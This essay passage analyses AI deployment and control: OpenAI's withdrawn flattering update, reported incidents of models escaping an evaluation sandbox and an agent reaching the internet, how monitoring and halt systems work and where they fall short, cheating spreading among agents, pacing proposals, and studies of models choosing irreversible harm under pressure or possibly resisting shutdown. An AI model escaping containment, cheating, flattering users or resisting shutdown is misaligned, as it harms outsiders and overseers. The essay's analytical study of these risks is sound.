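OpenAI's other checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on standard tests, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the test and trial results. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

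A thermostat with a faulty thermometer has the same problem. It steadily heats the room to the wrong temperature, and better regulation only makes it hold that temperature more reliably. Increasing the gain or taking more readings from the same thermometer does not help. OpenAI needed a different source of information, and it got one when users began posting the model's replies in public. People who had clicked the thumbs-up could then see from strangers' conversations that the model was flattering them all.

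### The case for releasing AI gradually

The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's broader argument for releasing AI in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that the best way to deal with the difficulties of deployment was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, people can find its faults while the stakes are low, governments have time to write rules, and society and AI can "co-evolve". OpenAI (2025) still listed iterative deployment among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* extends the approach to law, with governments agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as they learn.

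The best evidence for this approach is that release has revealed problems developers did not expect. Before OpenAI let outside programmers use GPT-3, its staff worried especially about political disinformation. In 2022 the company reported that the large-scale misuse it had seen included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A laboratory that had kept GPT-3 to itself would probably have gone on preparing for the wrong problem. OpenAI benefits from releasing its products and could count only the misuse it detected, but the flattery episode also supports the case for release, because millions of users found in a few days what internal tests had missed.

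In each of these successes, ordinary users could see the faults, the damage was mostly limited, and OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers. A company cannot replace copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon after a model has given them. Altman allowed for such cases in his essay, writing that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

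Species can also "co-evolve" while one harms the other, as wolves and moose did, and as viruses and the people they infect did. Mutual adjustment between society and AI would lead to a good result only if people could reject changes they disliked before they came to depend on them. Legislation may be too slow for this, because a company can release several models in the time it takes a parliament to pass one law.

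### Errors during testing and errors that spread

Gradual release also does little about a model that causes harm during testing. OpenAI's policy paper describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their intended environment. They compromised parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The staged-release policy was not designed to control this experiment, which harmed outsiders as well as OpenAI.

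Delay is more dangerous when an error spreads. Suppose an AI agent in a large team cheats at its task, and every honest agent that sees a cheat has a 40 per cent chance of copying it. If three honest agents see each cheat, one cheater produces 1.2 new ones on average. If a supervisor stops the copying after ten rounds, about 32 agents will have cheated, compared with about 225 after twenty rounds. If only two honest agents see each cheat, one cheater produces 0.8 new ones on average, and the cheating dies out after reaching about five agents in all.

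The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats each exposure as separate, although a real agent might see several others cheat. Still, the result suggests loosening the connections between the parts, as Ashby proposed for his machines.

### What a 35-second halt leaves out

OpenAI responded to a late correction by building a faster way to stop its models. In September 2026, one of its agents reached the internet from a training environment. It ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Two months later, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A companion article, *Control Room*, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The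 system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and if it breaks down, the models stop.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. The whole delay is

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

and the first two terms are usually much larger. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An agent that acts once a second could take 1,800 actions before the alert and 35 more during the halt. A faster switch is therefore worth little without better monitoring, the point Wiener had made with his ataxia patients. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* draws the general rule from information theory that a regulator fails if corrective information reaches it too slowly, however good its other parts are.

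OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning a model writes before it acts, along with its internal state, for warning signs. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If staff cannot clear the warning in time, the run stops. This default is sensible because safety does not depend on a tired engineer reaching a conclusion at night. But if most alarms are false, staff will be under pressure to clear them quickly. OpenAI also acknowledges that monitoring written reasoning has limits. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it watches. A company in a close race will notice that extra computing every day but see the benefit only when something goes wrong.

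OpenAI decides what counts as suspicious and who may restart a job. In its own Preparedness Framework, the company also promises to halt work on any model that reaches the framework's highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, although European law now requires leading developers to have some policy of this kind. People outside the company can read the threshold and complain about it, but they cannot order a halt.

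### A brake that nobody wants to use first

Quickly halting one job does not slow the development of new models. By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies thought that slowing development might also be necessary. On 28 July, employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown at that time, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios,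 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The signatories wanted government help because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose each of two companies would most like to race while its rival slows down, and would least like to slow down while its rival races. Both would prefer slowing down together to racing together. But whatever the rival does, each company does better by racing, so both race. Wiener had expected agreements between such players to collapse because each gains by breaking them. Detecting and penalizing cheating would reduce that gain. This is the strongest reason to develop the tools for detecting it before anyone needs them.

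The statement's signatories asked for a way to slow development but didn't specify how fast it should go or who would decide. Leaving these questions open probably made the statement easier to sign.

In November, Amodei made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), setting out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of frontier development. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI promises great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they go slowly enough. To limit self-improvement, he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

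This wait is a deliberate delay in the loop. Delay weakens negative feedback, because the correction arrives late, but it also slows positive feedback. If a generation of models takes *T* days to build and each must then wait *w* days before helping with the next, progress runs at *T*/(*T* + *w*) of its former speed. The table shows the reduction.

| Days to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
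|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 60 | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 58% | 86% | 90% |

The rule therefore slows development only a little when progress is slow and a great deal when it is fast, as a good brake should. It also limits how quickly generations can follow one another. With a 60-day wait, there could be at most about six in a year, even if each took no time to build. These figures are upper limits on the rule's effect, because a company could keep working with its people and its older models during the wait.

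The version Anthropic has adopted is much weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, though it may extend this over time. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. It does, but the wait also has to be long enough for people to find the model's faults. Anthropic needed two months to detect and report one false police tip. People monitoring a new model more closely might find a similar fault sooner, but two weeks leaves little room for error.

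Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. It says it used some of this time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but the company seems to have had plenty of useful work to do while it waited.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape the rules to suit itself. The objection has some force, because an equal wait for every developer would preserve the leader's lead, and large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. But a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still make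 AI safer, so Sacks's charge does not show that the wait would fail.

Who would choose the number of days matters more. At present Anthropic chooses, and it chose fewer days than its chief executive recommended for everyone. Under Amodei's legislation the government would set the limit, but it would probably rely on the companies to explain what their models can do. An agency with its own evaluators inside the laboratories could answer much of Sacks's objection, provided the companies could not redact the evidence before the agency saw it.

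## Harmony in optimistic visions of AI

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) takes its title from Brautigan's poem, but the poem appears only as a link in the first footnote. Amodei describes what powerful AI could do for people if everything went right, and he says nothing about a balance between people, machines and other animals. One of his suggestions for eradicating diseases such as malaria is to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry them by releasing a genetic change that spreads through the wild population. This may be worth doing, but Bateson warned against this kind of single-minded intervention.

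### What Amodei predicts and what could slow it

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects biology to advance as far in the 5 to 10 years after this AI arrives as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. He thinks this could cure most mental illness, reduce cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

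He does not expect progress to be instant, because intelligence is only one of the things it needs. He lists five limits:

1. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
2. Some fields lack data, and better reasoning cannot always make up for that.
3. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
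5. Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack a chip.

The first limit alone makes a large difference. If a treatment takes six years of thinking and four years of experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the total from ten years to just over four. Amodei answers that many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once. Each would still take years, but there would be far more of them every year.

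These limits slow growth without holding anything at a set point, and Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of them eventually, so his essay doesn't rely on equilibrium. He does describe two harmful feedback loops in society. In one, corruption and poverty make each other worse. In the other, the people least able to make good decisions may refuse the technology that would help them decide better, and so fall further behind.

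He admits that his economic hopes are less certain than his medical ones. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of such growth would raise an income of $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's level. Five years would raise it only to about $5,000, and population growth would lower both figures.

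Amodei is least hopeful about peace. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy as he thinks it will favour health, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain a military lead, then offer AI's benefits to countries that cooperate. Any resulting stability would come from one side's superior power rather than from mutual adjustment.

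Amodei comes closer to harmony at the end of the essay, where he suggests that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation tend to draw people onto the same side. He presents this as a direction humanity was already moving in, at least as a statistical tendency, rather than a balance it returns to. He also briefly considers an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly. This resembles the last stanza of Brautigan's poem, in which machines look after people. Amodei calls it one possibility among several, all with many problems.

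### Feedback loops that are meant to run away

Other optimists centred their visions on growth. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He saw a second self-reinforcing loop in the economy, where the value AI creates pays for more data centres, and expected a third once robots could build other robots. If a million robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years.

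Altman called this singularity gentle because he expected each step to seem manageable as people got used to the one before. He also wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it. Those two steps and society's ability to adapt would be the corrective part of his vision. But people do not necessarily adapt faster when the technology improves faster. For example, a worker might need three years to retrain for a job that lasts only two.

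The American investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), proposing to place intelligence and energy "in a positive feedback loop" and drive both to infinity. Cyberneticists such as Wiener had usually treated runaway feedback as a fault. Andreessen also listed "the limits of growth" among the ideas he thought had demoralised society.

He named Buckminster Fuller, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly among his movement's "patron saints", which documents his links to the counterculture. He took from them a confidence in tools and decentralised systems, but not Brand's later insistence that living things depend on one another.

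Andreessen does include one form of negative feedback, market discipline. A seller who attracts no buyers has to change or close. This would correct Wiener's bottle manufacturer, though late. It would not correct a company whose product satisfied its customers but harmed other people. It also would not limit the growth of the whole economy, and Andreessen does not want it to.

### How Amodei's emphasis changed

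In 2024 Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the other limits would keep the effect smaller than people might imagine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he treated this feedback loop as a main reason for concern. He wrote that it was speeding up every month and might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

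He also became more worried about jobs. His 2024 essay had argued that people would keep an economic role for some time, because if AI did 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent would become more valuable. In 2026 he still described this as the usual pattern, but doubted it would hold for AI. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but AI would also be good at many of the new jobs. He added that labour markets are slow to reach a new equilibrium, so even a successful adjustment could be very painful.

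Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test the largest models, and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. Amodei also feared that the economy might get stuck in a state of very fast growth and very high inequality, which would be stable but harmful.

In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. By November, Amodei was stressing that AI's risks depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He has remained hopeful about medicine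 but has relied less and less on things working out by themselves.

### Harmony in China's AI principles

In some visions of AI, people and machines adjust to each other. In June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Chinese government published eight principles for governing AI. The first, usually translated as "harmony and friendliness", includes promoting harmony between people and machines.

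The Chinese idea of harmony is much older than cybernetics. In a story from the *Zuo Tradition*, a chronicle of about the fourth century BCE, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a fish soup. The cook balances vinegar, salt and plums, adding what the soup lacks and reducing what is too strong. Yan Ying warns that a minister who always agrees with his ruler is like water added to water. The Confucian *Analects* also distinguish harmony from sameness.

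The cook's corrections resemble negative feedback only by coincidence. In the story, somebody has to decide how the soup should taste, and later writers on self-regulation often left that person out.

China has a strong cybernetic tradition too. Qian Xuesen, Song Jian's patron, published the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. But the word "harmony" in the AI principles probably comes from "harmonious society", a phrase with Confucian overtones that Hu Jintao's government promoted from 2004. Internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. As the joke implied, a government can create the appearance of harmony by silencing disagreement, which is what Yan Ying warned against. The committee's principle of "agile governance" is closer to cybernetics, since it calls on governments to look for new risks and keep revising their rules.

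Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who served on the committee, has developed the idea of mutual adjustment furthest. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed *co-alignment*, in which people and AI would shape their values together until they formed a "sustainable symbiotic society". People would supervise the AI and make the final decisions, while the AI would develop self-awareness and empathy so that it treated people well without being told to.

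This resembles Licklider's partnership between people and computers, but Zeng hopes the partnership will last. However, two sides that adjust to each other can both go wrong, just as two people who keep setting their watches by each other's can agree on the wrong time. People's values could drift towards whatever is easy for an AI to satisfy. Giving people the final decision offers some protection, but only while they can still judge the AI's advice independently.

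### Growing AI like a forest

A more radical proposal is to train AI without human goals. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, argues that training AI on measures of what people want will always encourage it to exploit the difference between the measure and the aim. He proposes that researchers instead act like foresters, who control the soil and water but let the trees grow by themselves. He calls this change the OMEGA shift.

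His vocabulary clearly borrows from cybernetics. He calls his artificial organisms *autopoietic*, meaning that they maintain themselves. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term in the early 1970s, while working closely with cyberneticists, and Stafford Beer wrote a preface to their work.

Each of Zare's organisms is a small neural network of 5 to 50 nodes living on a grid. Streams of text, numbers and signals pass over the grid like sunlight. An organism gains energy by predicting the data that will reach it next, and spends energy on computing and on staying alive. It dies when its energy runs out, and can reproduce once it has about twice the energy it started with. For a given volume of data, the gain is proportional to

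C = (values read / active nodes) × e^(−error)

An organism therefore earns more by making accurate predictions with few nodes. Zare expects some organisms to start feeding on the output of others, which would create a food chain and drive the organisms to become more intelligent.

Zare argues that the organisms could not exploit a gap between a measure and its aim, because the energy rule does not refer to human aims. But the rule can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose two organisms each read ten values. One uses five nodes and has an error of 0.5, so *C* is 2 × 0.61, or about 1.2. The other uses a single node and has an error of 2, so *C* is 10 × 0.14, or about 1.4. The worse predictor gains more energy and has fewer nodes to run. Zare recognises this danger and would set the energy needed to stay alive high enough to starve such an organism, but in this example that would starve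 the better predictor too. He leaves the search for workable settings to planned experiments.

Zare reports no experiments of his own and relies on earlier programs such as Tierra and Avida, in which digital organisms evolved both cooperation and parasitism. The parasitism is a bad sign for a system whose safety depends on its ecology. Removing human aims from the rule also removes any reason for the organisms to be useful or kind to people. Zare says that his framework does not guarantee safety, and that the researcher would control the environment but not what evolves in it.

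### Do language models favour living things?

Northen and Wang (2026), of Bioaligned Labs, took a more modest approach in *Bioalignment* and tested whether existing models value living systems. They hope that a model that treats nature as a source of useful, poorly understood solutions would be less likely to destroy it. Lovelock similarly hoped that machines would protect the living world because they needed it.

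They wrote 50 engineering problems about materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. For each one, a model estimated how likely six sources of ideas were to produce something better than the best existing technology. Three of the sources were biological and three synthetic. For a material stronger than carbon fibre, for example, they included the club of the mantis shrimp and a library of synthetic polymers. The score was

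average probability for biological sources − average probability for synthetic sources

Seven of the ten models scored below zero, several of them only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at +0.22, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest, at −0.14. Northen and Wang then trained two small models on text from 6,636 papers about biological solutions. One model's score rose from −0.14 to −0.01 and the other's from −0.11 to −0.06, with no loss of general ability.

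The experiment is good evidence that a little training can change a model's stated preferences, but weak evidence about whether a model would protect nature. A low score might reflect correct answers, since nobody knows which sources would work best. A model that valued the structure of the shrimp's club might also have no reason to protect shrimps after copying that structure. In addition, Northen and Wang developed the questions with Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked first.

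*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) starts from Fuller's expectation that computers would help people manage the planet rationally. Northen and Wang suspected that models give environmentally friendly answers when doing so requires no sacrifice but abandon them under pressure. Their second study tested decisions instead of opinions. In 22 of their scenarios, a model could choose an option that was good for everyone or one that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They increased the pressure in six steps.

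They gave these scenarios to an open model, Qwen3-30B, and to three copies that they had trained with increasing intensity on examples of outcomes that benefited people, nature and AI together. The table shows how often each model chose irreversible harm.

| Pressure on the model | Original | Lightest training | Medium training | Heaviest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
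| A performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One measure as the only goal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A threat to decommission it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Training helped a great deal, but the most heavily trained copy was the least reliable of the three. Northen and Wang had expected the opposite and have no firm explanation. All the trained copies went ahead in 16 cases where acting was right, such as controlling crop pests, so they were not simply refusing everything.

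Northen and Wang then told the models to talk about sustainability while basing their decisions on short-term business figures. Even without other pressure, the original model now chose irreversible harm in 20 of the 22 scenarios, while the lightly trained copy did so in only 2. Such an instruction could therefore make a model's behaviour worse while improving its language.

The differences between the trained copies are less certain because each result comes from a single run. When Northen and Wang updated only the software that ran the original model, its overall score fell from 0.250 to 0.196, a change two-thirds as large as the spread among the trained copies. However, the order of the copies stayed the same in several versions of the test run on matching software.

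Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that companies offer to the public. Two never chose the harmful option, while the worst scored 0.93 overall, where 1 means always choosing it. They conclude that most of these models show only shallow concern for nature. But when they compared the models' words with their actions, only six models triggered a warning, and ten gave no usable statement of concern to compare. They also disclose a possible bias, since Claude models helped write the scenarios and were among the best performers.

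The main test is also limited as evidence for harmony because every scenario contained an option that benefited everyone. In a separate set of 64 scenarios, what helped one side could harm another. Even the lightly trained copy made choices that counted as harmful in 20 of these without pressure and in 24 under maximum pressure. Northen and Wang have not yet worked out whose interests it sacrificed.

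Under their training, the AI's own continued capability is also one of the three things to protect. This causes no trouble while everyone's interests agree. But if people want to switch the AI off, that conflicts with preserving its capability, and a model that had learned to value its capability might resist.

### If institutions no longer need people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes the main argument against expecting society to adjust to AI in people's favour. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

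If AI takes over this work, people lose that influence even if no AI system rebels. Each company that replaces its staff gains an advantage, so its rivals do the same. The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies made rich by AI can lobby for laws that favour more automation, and with fewer workers paying taxes, the government has less reason to resist the lobbying.

Kulveit and his colleagues draw mainly on economics and political history, but the problem they describe resembles that of a thermostat with a low gain. Such a thermostat responds weakly to changes in temperature, so a leaky room ends up further from its set point. Similarly, if people lose influence over a government, it may drift further from what they want before their objections have any effect, even if their votes and protests look the same as before.

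Amodei accepts much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may fail without that need. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warned that an automated army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse.

One reply is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. People could also own shares in AI companies or receive an income funded by taxes on those companies. Norway grew rich from oil, which needs few workers, and remained a democracy that saves the proceeds for its citizens.

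These examples show that dependence on their labour is not the only thing that protects people. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and many governments that became rich from oil without stable democratic institutions have given their citizens little say. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire and can strike for better pensions. The replies therefore support securing people's rights and their share of the wealth while they still have the influence to insist on them.

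Another reply is that AI could give people new influence. Amodei suggested in 2024 that everyone might carry an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. The adviser could help people organise and see through propaganda, but it could not replace the leverage of a strike if the government and its suppliers no longer needed the strikers' work.

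The political theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff argues, partly in work with Felix Maschewski, that cybernetic thinking narrows politics when technology companies and governments treat society as a system to monitor and steer. People become sources of data, and conflict becomes a disturbance to remove instead of a legitimate dispute about how to live. On this view, even a system that responded perfectly to people's behaviour could leave them with no say in its purpose.

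Her criticism fits some hopes for AI better than others. Amodei wants AI to gather citizens' opinions and help them find common ground, which could improve a debate or could let officials declare it finished. But feedback does not have to narrow politics. An election is also a feedback loop, and unlike the dials Beer proposed for Chilean television viewers, it lets voters replace the people who choose the targets.
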